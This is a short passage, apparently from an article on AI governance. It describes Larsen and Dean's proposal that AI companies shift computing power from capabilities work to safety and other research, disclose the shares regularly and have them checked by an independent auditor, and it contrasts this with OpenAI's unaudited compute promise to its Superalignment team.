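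Larsen and Dean's proposal would do more to fill such a gap, because it would shift computing power toward research such as safety as well as gain time. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 4% on other research, including safety. Cutting the share for capabilities to 19% lets the company raise the share for other research to 11%. The company would regularly disclose these figures, and an independent auditor would check them. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team had no such check.
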